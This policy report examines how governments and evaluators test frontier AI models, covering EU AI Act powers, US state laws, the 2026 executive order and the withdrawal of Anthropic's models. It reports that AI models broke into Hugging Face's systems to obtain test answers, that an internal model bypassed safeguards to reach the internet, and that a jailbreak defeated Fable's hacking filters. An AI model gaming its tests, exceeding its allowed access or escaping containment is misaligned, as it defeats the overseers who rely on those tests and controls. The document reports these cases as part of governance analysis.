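Evaluation bodies usually begin pre-deployment testing when a developer prepares to release a model. By then the company's staff may have used the model for months and may have trained a better one. A model that the company never releases may never undergo outside testing. Internal models also often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to the company's code and computers.

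In the lead-time example, suppose a company uses each new model internally for four months before outsiders test it. By the time they do, the company's best internal model may already handle tasks twice as long. To protect people from the internal model, the warning threshold has to be a task length of 2 hours instead of 4.

Incidents in 2026 show that a model can cause harm before release. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* describes how a pre-release OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to ExploitGym, an internal cybersecurity test they were taking with deliberately reduced guardrails. Business Standard reports that in September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of most of its most capable models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised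 access to the internet.

An internal model can also matter without escaping. METR needed unreleased models to estimate how much faster Anthropic's progress had become, and the lattice algorithm came from unreleased models as well. Mehta says internal systems are among the least governed, because most product rules take effect at release. The EU's AI Act places some duties on general-purpose models during development, but it largely doesn't cover tools that a company never intends to sell. The qualified alert is therefore weakest for internal models, which outsiders know least about.

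Governments could start tests at other moments, such as the end of training, the first day of internal use or a large increase in what the model may reach. Mehta's system would recalculate a model's score whenever its reach changed. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a small step of this kind, an experimental 14-day wait between training a frontier model and letting staff use it to improve later models. That would be long enough for several short tests but not for a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, and the company can end the experiment when it likes. Outsiders would also need to know that the 14 days had started.

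### Reporting accidents in training and testing

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while companies train or test AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices are aimed particularly at pre-deployment agents with reduced safeguards and other high-risk systems that the public never sees.

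The reporting uses two definitions, which the National Law Review gives. An "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence") occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A "near-miss" stops short of this but presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident.

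The last three practices concern reporting. A company should tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including third parties it only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with the people dealing with the damage. It should meet its existing legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses, explaining what the agent did and why. It should also inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

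Under these practices, OpenAI should have told Australia about the Medicare breach, since Australia owned the compromised system. But the practices were published after the breach, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. The near-miss reports may be more valuable, because a near-miss reveals a danger without anyone being harmed. But companies have the least reason to volunteer these reports when nobody outside would otherwise find out.

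A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to CISA, but CISA was still working on the final rule in September 2026. The SC Media opinion article *One report, many missions* judges such a system by what CISA does with the reports, such as combining those from several victims to reveal a wider campaign. CISA could do the same with reports about AI agents if companies described incidents in the same way. Participants at a NIST workshop in May asked for common formats, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

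The practices still leave out the findings an early-warning system needs most. If a developer tells an unreleased model to attack a test network and the model succeeds for the first time, it has done what its operator asked. That is neither an incident nor a near-miss, so the developer can follow the practices without telling anyone.

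## How a test result can bind a developer

A developer can ignore a voluntary practice with few consequences. Contracts, licences and recall orders are harder to ignore, and a government can tie any of them to a test result. The table lists six forms of control, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | What the result must prove | Who decides | How the developer can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
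| Publication | Only what the test measured; nobody passes or fails | The evaluation body, or the developer where a law makes it publish | No formal route, though it can publish a reply |
| A company's own commitment | That the model has reached a level the company chose | The company | It needs no appeal, since it can rewrite the commitment |
| A legal duty triggered by a threshold | That the model is above or below a line in the law | The developer at first, then the regulator | It can offer the regulator contrary evidence, then go to court |
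| A condition of government purchase | That the product meets the buyer's stated requirement | The purchasing agency | It can ask for a review or challenge the award of the contract |
| Approval before release | That the model is safe enough | The regulator | It can go to court where the law allows, while the product waits |
| Withdrawal after release | That the model poses a serious risk or breaks the law | The regulator | It can go to court, usually while the order stands |

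When a model needs approval before release, the developer has to show that it is safe enough, whereas a regulator that wants to withdraw a model after release has to show that it is dangerous. Many tests of AI models are inconclusive, and such a result keeps a model off the market if it needs approval but leaves it on the market if the regulator has to justify withdrawal.

Publishing a test result can be enough to make a developer change its product. IBM updated its face-analysis systems after Gender Shades reported their errors, though no law required it to. Purchasing rules have more force, and a buyer can reject a product for missing a stated requirement without showing that it is dangerous. Virginia's police purchasing rules worked this way, but the state's list of approved software could not stop a shop from using an algorithm that was not on it. In US federal contracting, a losing bidder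 can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress.

### Compute first, then capability

Nobody can test every AI model for every danger, so many rules filter in two steps. The amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations, determines which developers the rule covers. The model's capabilities then determine what those developers must do.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a developer can contest this presumption with evidence from the model's capabilities that it does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative.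 California's law sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

Computing power is a convenient first step because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A model also cannot lower this amount by underperforming on tests. A rule based on computing power can work without agreement on which abilities count as dangerous.

As a measure of risk it is poor, mainly because training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor g each year. A model that would have taken C operations today will take

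C / g^t

after t years. With C = 10^26 and g = 6, the figure falls below the EU's line in about 1.3 years, and after two years it is about 2.8 × 10^24. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. After training, a model gains ability from tools and repeated attempts, which the count leaves out. A small model trained only on genetic sequences could matter more to a biosecurity agency than a huge chatbot. And the count takes no account of safeguards, or of whether a company guards a model or lets anyone download it.

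The threshold also catches models that are no longer unusual. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Raising it would exempt the ordinary models but miss more efficient models that are dangerous, so no single threshold can fix both problems. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the Commission has described training compute as an "imperfect proxy", although the Commission was discussing the lower threshold that helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission can change the systemic-risk threshold or add benchmarks through delegated acts, without a new Act. In April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update.

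### What the EU can demand

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developer must also attack its own model to find weaknesses, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. But few standardised protocols exist. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that the Act makes evaluation a legal duty without defining it technically, which leaves developers to do so.

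The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet Article 55 of the AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a framework that sorts risk into levels, largely by what a model can do, and states which levels it will accept. For each new model, it sends the AI Office a report that gives its test results and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet Article 55, but has to find its own way to show that it does.

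Under the code, the company still decides how dangerous a model may be. The AI Office can disagree and demand documents under Article 91. If the documents are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for source code, model weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access that employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, which helps keep the test questions secret. Anthropic gave METR roughly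 this kind of access by invitation and can withdraw it. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses and must state this in its request.

Under the regulation, the Commission must also consider whether outside experts are independent, looking at shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

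If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", Article 93 lets the Commission demand that the developer reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101 it can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before it has evaluated the model or opened proceedings for a fine, if it sees a risk of serious damage and, on first examination, a breach of the Act.

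A developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing, and can ask for the documents behind them. The file may contain other companies' secrets and perhaps details of tests that would lose their value if developers saw them. The regulation therefore lets a few named outside lawyers and technical experts see unredacted documents, but they may not work for the developer or pass on what they read. The Commission's internal documents stay confidential. Using outside experts partly eases the conflict between a company's right to see the evidence and the need to keep dangerous findings secret, though the company has to trust experts who cannot tell it everything they have seen. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

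### What the EU has used so far

These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU had just delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

By early December, the Commission had publicly used only its mildest power, the request for information. It sent the first batch in late August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than thirty companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), but most of the requests concerned copyright and summaries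 of training data (Mondaq).

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins are a harder test of the law. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more, including information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

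The Act may not cover unreleased models. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the break-ins. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's middle position, that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's guidelines support this argument, because they start a model's lifecycle at its first large pre-training run and expect the developer to manage risks throughout. The official's position is easier to defend but gives little protection, since the law would apply only after a model had escaped, and a dangerous test result on a contained model would not bind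 its developer.

The Commission prefers to start with voluntary discussions and expects to use its formal powers when these fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It also has limited capacity to contradict a developer. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports, but for now the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders that asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' computing power figures and evaluation results.

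Even so, the EU is an exception. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Outside the EU, the study found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, and only 22 per cent of the provisions it mapped were binding law. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so in most places enforcement begins after harm has occurred. The paper is a working draft that counts provisions without measuring their effect. Its sample also leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier models are developed.

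### California, New York and the federal draft

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and which capability thresholds they use. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

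No California official approves the thresholds. A company can set one so high that no model will cross it for years and still comply with the law, as long as it publishes the threshold and keeps to it. The law penalizes a company for breaking the commitments in its published framework. The company can change the framework, but it must publish the change and give a reason.

New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger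 to life. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies.

A federal law could replace both laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies build AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said in a question-and-answer document that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Critics complained that this could simply mean abolishing them, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and trade unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours.

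Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes what the draft would require of developers in return. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety plan and, before each release, disclose which risks they had assessed, the results and their response. Every six months, a licensed auditor with full access to records, staff and systems would check whether they were following the plan. CAISI would license these auditors, called "independent verification organizations", and receive $300 million over three years. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful autonomous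 action.

These audits would be much stronger than anything the September White House pact requires. But the auditor would check a company against its own plan, as in California, and the audit and disclosure rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The draft had not become law by the autumn. Its drafters split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which would set obligations according to what a system can do. The Act was introduced on 23 July and had not had a hearing as of 17 September. Obernolte hoped for one in November and said the bills could be recombined in time for a floor vote in December.

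### China's review before release

China already requires a review before release, though mainly for a different danger. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers of services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). Although this is formally a filing, in practice a company waits for the regulator to accept it before offering a chatbot to the public.

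*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, published in 2024 by China's cybersecurity standards committee, sets pass marks for testing a model. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer. The questions mostly concern forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking.

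The Chinese marks work because the state has decided which answers are acceptable and does not have to persuade anyone else. But the second refusal test is worth copying, since it stops a provider from passing by making the model refuse everything. American testing before release focuses mainly on cyberattacks and national security, and Carvao warns that without statutory limits, clear standards, timelines, appeal rights and protection from political interference, it could drift into a licensing regime. CAISI's experience in 2026 supports the concern about political interference.

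### A threshold the company sets itself

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic based the judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models.

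An expectation is a sensible trigger for early warning, because a company that waits for a measured speed-up will start preparing too late. But an expectation is much harder to check than a measurement. METR could recalculate Anthropic's indicators for August and disagree about what they meant, whereas nobody can recalculate a forecast in this way. Another company with the same evidence could expect slower progress and so have no obligation to act.

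Five days earlier, METR had published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. By relying on future models in its filing, Anthropic could accept that the threshold applied without conceding that it had been late. The filing does not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

Anthropic wrote the threshold, judged when it was met and decided what would follow. Several outsiders can check parts of this. METR can criticise the evidence in public, within the limits on what it may reveal. California's attorney general can act if a company covered by the law breaks its published framework, and the EU's AI Office can question the reasoning of a company that signed the code. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in an S-1, so a safety claim there carries more legal weight than the same claim in a blog post. Of these outsiders,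 only the AI Office might be able to make Anthropic adopt a lower threshold, and it has not yet tried to overrule any company's threshold.

### From a score to a rule

A test score is evidence, but a legal duty needs a rule clear enough for a developer to know in advance whether it applies. Suppose a law banned any model that succeeds in more than 20 per cent of its attempts to take over a practice network. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a full takeover in three of ten attempts. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, which includes rates both below and above the legal limit.

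Suppose the limit is a 20 per cent success rate and a model succeeds in three of ten attempts. Whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. The developer could not prove that the model was under the limit, and the regulator could not prove that it was over, because a model with a true rate of exactly 20 per cent would succeed three or more times in ten about a third of the time. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval would narrow to about 21 to 40 per cent, and the regulator could prove that the model was over the limit.

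More attempts would resolve only the statistical uncertainty. The developer could still argue that the practice network had no defenders, or that the testers switched off filters that every customer faces. The regulator could reply that a better scaffold would have raised the score. To prevent this dispute, the law would have to fix the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the model version and who bears the burden of proof. Developers could then train for those tasks, and models would become too capable for them, as happened with AISI's hardest range the first time anyone used it. El Filali and Bedar think regulators leave the method open partly for this reason. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration judges AI evidence by whether it is credible for its intended use and sets no fixed performance mark.

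The alternative to a pass mark is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. An operator cannot run an installation until the regulator accepts its case. An AI developer might concede that its model can take over a small company's network, then argue that filters, monitoring and checks on customers make serious misuse unlikely. The regulator would look for the weakest step in that argument and test it.

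A safety case can cover factors that a score leaves out. Two models with the same hacking score may deserve different decisions if one stays on its developer's computers and the other is released with open weights. A safety case can also address a danger that no standard test measures, provided that somebody thinks of it. But the developer writes the argument and knows more than the regulator, which may accept a persuasive document because it has too few specialists to find the flaw. Two companies with similar models may also get different decisions. Appeals are harder too, because a court can easily check whether a model scored above a published mark, but with a safety case it will usually review only whether the regulator considered the evidence and gave adequate reasons.

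For frontier models, it would probably be better to use capability scores to decide which developers must make a safety case. The EU already does something similar with computing power, since passing 10^25 operations creates a presumption that the developer can rebut. If a model succeeded in, say, two of ten attempts, its developer would have to make a safety case to the regulator before release, and it would matter much less whether the true success rate was 15 or 25 per cent. The threshold could be low, because a developer that crossed it would have to write a document and accept some weeks' delay, but would not lose the product.

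Someone would still have to replace the tasks as models mastered them, and a law that named one test would become outdated when the test did. Virginia's legislature avoided this by naming NIST as the tester and letting the purchasing agency choose among NIST's datasets. But it wrote the 98 per cent accuracy mark into the statute, so only the legislature could change it.

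## The American case of 2026

In 2026 the United States had no federal law making an AI model's release depend on a test. But in June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. Both happened while the administration was setting up a testing programme it called voluntary.

### The order of 2 June

The programme followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of the president's order would have made vetting before release mandatory. By May, developers would have voluntarily given the government up to 90 days of access under the draft, but President Trump still declined to sign it. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration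 with AI Developers* (2026) attributes his refusal to concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness in AI.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. A commentary in the LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* called it almost identical to the leaked draft, except that the 90-day window had become 30 days. Thirty days is plenty for cyber tests like AISI's, in which a single attempt usually takes less than a day. A trial as long as the eight-week biology study by Hong and colleagues would fit into 90 days but not 30. The order covers only cyber abilities, so the shorter window matters little for now, but officials who wanted to add biology later would find it too short for such trials, which provide the best kind of evidence.

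Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities", including a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and the president's science adviser. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early. The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, so the public may wait much longer.

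The threshold only identifies the models that the government wants to see. The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release and no procedure for handling a bad result. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Under Section 5, the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that disputed a designation could not rely on the order in court.

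Section 3(c) is only a limited promise not to require licences. It provides that nothing in section 3 may be "construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This limits what officials can do under section 3 but does not stop them from using other laws. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing through this order anyway, because that would have required an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

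Other parts of the order were meant to help cyber defenders. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The clearinghouse somewhat resembles the coordinator in the 2024 disclosure proposal, but it collects software flaws, so there would still be no obvious place to report findings about what a model can do.

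### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after the signing, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos (Brennan Center, 2026). According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the department told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers in order to comply. Transformer argues that the government knew the order would have this effect and wanted the models off the market for Americans too.

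An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The administration was worried that a jailbreak, apparently reported by Amazon, might let ordinary users reach the hacking abilities that Fable's filters were supposed to block. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which could happen within weeks. The June order had set 2 July as the deadline for several steps of that kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On this account, the ban was meant to give defenders time to prepare.

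Within a week the administration was stating a different condition, that Anthropic must fix the jailbreak. The government could meet the first condition itself, but the second depended on Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued in *AI #173* that nobody could meet the second, because a model that is good at writing secure code also understands insecure code. In his view, Anthropic could either stop trying to block such requests or remove much of Fable's programming skill.

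Experts also disagreed about whether the safeguards had failed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the White House's report on the jailbreak. She told The Atlantic that IT experts had asked Fable to help find and repair bugs, and that this was "the model working as intended" for defence (quoted in Willison, 2026). She had received the report from Anthropic, the company under restriction, though she said it was not paying her. Her account does not rule out other evidence that officials kept to themselves. CAISI ran into the same difficulty when it tested GLM-5.2 in July.

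CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and the center's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. Yet Transformer found in July that these tests seem to have had little influence on what happened. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a contest among people with influence over the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. This account rests largely on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, and it doesn't rule out that someone involved in the decision had read CAISI's results. But the ban was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

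Politics also helped to bring the models back. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for demands friendlier to industry. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, so CAISI had some part in the talks. Fable returned around the end of June, about when OpenAI previewed its own new model, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

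The legal basis of the ban was doubtful. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But an essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security has said potential access to controlled technology is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. A ban that lasts only weeks may also end before a court can rule on it.

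### OpenAI's limited preview

On 26 June, two weeks after the ban, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes both statements.

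Steptoe put the number of approved organisations at about 20. Their names were not public, and others had no way to apply. OpenAI complied but said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default".

Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began. Access during the preview was limited to allow assessments of the model's capabilities, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77*. Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the delay and the approval. An evaluation may have informed the clearance, but the public never learned what result would have led to a refusal.

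Thirteen days is a modest delay for a useful test, but a delay is harder to plan around when nobody knows its length in advance. Companies outside the group also had to wait while others used the best model, without knowing how those others had qualified. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, leaders at the G7 summit in June reportedly discussed a trusted-partner scheme that would guarantee their countries access to advanced models.

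### The framework of August

Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On 4 August the White House showed the draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It had no plans to publish the framework, and only companies that might take part would know the details, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

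The public knows about the framework only through leaks. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that it covers closed models made in the United States that show state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity and hacking on performance benchmarks. People familiar with it expected it to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX, and warned that a developer and the White House could disagree about what counts as state-of-the-art. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that "national-security risk", another part of the definition, was equally unclear. Officials from several parts of the administration would run the review together, so no single agency would be answerable for it.

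The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). This spares companies that are trying to catch up, but the government forgoes an early look at models that nobody can recall after release. The exemption matters less for Chinese models, because their developers would be unlikely to hand them over and CAISI can download and test them once they are released. Some American makers of open models disliked the exemption because customers might prefer a closed model that the government had approved. The day after the exemption became known, the Daily Signal reported that officials were considering including open models after all.

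Under the reported terms, companies should submit a model as close to launch as possible, so that the government tests nearly the same product customers get. But staff may have been using earlier versions for months by then. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and the company's employees would have limited access to it. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* reports an objection from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that staff might then work with earlier versions that have weaker safeguards. The restrictions would protect the finished model against theft but could make internal use riskier.

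The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters a great deal to Britain, because AISI has tested several American models before release. By early December, the White House had neither published the framework nor announced a revision. The White House pact of September covers companies' own controls and sets no public standard for the government's review.

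Meanwhile the government's own testers were losing independence. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that staff of CAISSI (formerly CAISI) had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Fall had resigned, and the center had no permanent head. Some people thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute findings that the industry disliked.

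### Secrecy and speed

The administration has a good argument for classifying the benchmark. Developers could train a model to pass a published test, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from it which attacks worry Washington most. Keeping the threshold secret also prevents attackers from learning which models the NSA considers dangerous.

Keeping the whole framework secret is harder to justify. A defender could say that the procedures reveal how the government stores unreleased models, and that companies will share more if their dealings stay private. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank sceptical of regulation, accepted that there may be good reason to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Twenty-eight groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, took a similar position in a letter of 9 September,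 published as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might withhold some portions for confidentiality or security, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

The letter also argued that a rulebook shared only with the largest companies could help them shape the market and capture the regulator. Start-ups cannot prepare for a review whose terms they have not seen. The LessWrong commentary noted that even at the large companies most staff lack security clearance, so the people who build a model may not know how the government judges it. Democratic senators demanded access to the framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed freedom of information requests.

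The administration also argues for speed. In the order, Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation", and the 30-day limit, the voluntary terms and the exemption for open models all keep the burden down. The executive branch produced a framework in two months, while the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in mid-September. Open models trail the leading ones by a few months, so rules from Congress might have come after the danger had spread. But publishing the procedures would not have taken longer, so the need for speed does not explain the secrecy.

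### Licensing in all but name

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice as early as June, citing Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, reached the same conclusion in an article by Adam Conner, who also wrote the October piece on open questions. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing system, but argues that the ban on Anthropic's models served as a threat to every other developer, so a later "request" had the force of an order. Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns later arose.

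Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a developer that refuses. The government forced Anthropic's models off the market after the company declined to pause, and gave OpenAI clearance after it agreed to. That looks like a licensing system with a penalty for operating without a licence, but two cases are weak evidence of a rule. Anthropic's case was also unusual because the Defense Department had already labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use, and Anthropic was suing over the label. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June ban was motivated by safety or by hostility to the company. A different developer might have been able to refuse without being penalised, though developers would be reluctant to take that risk.

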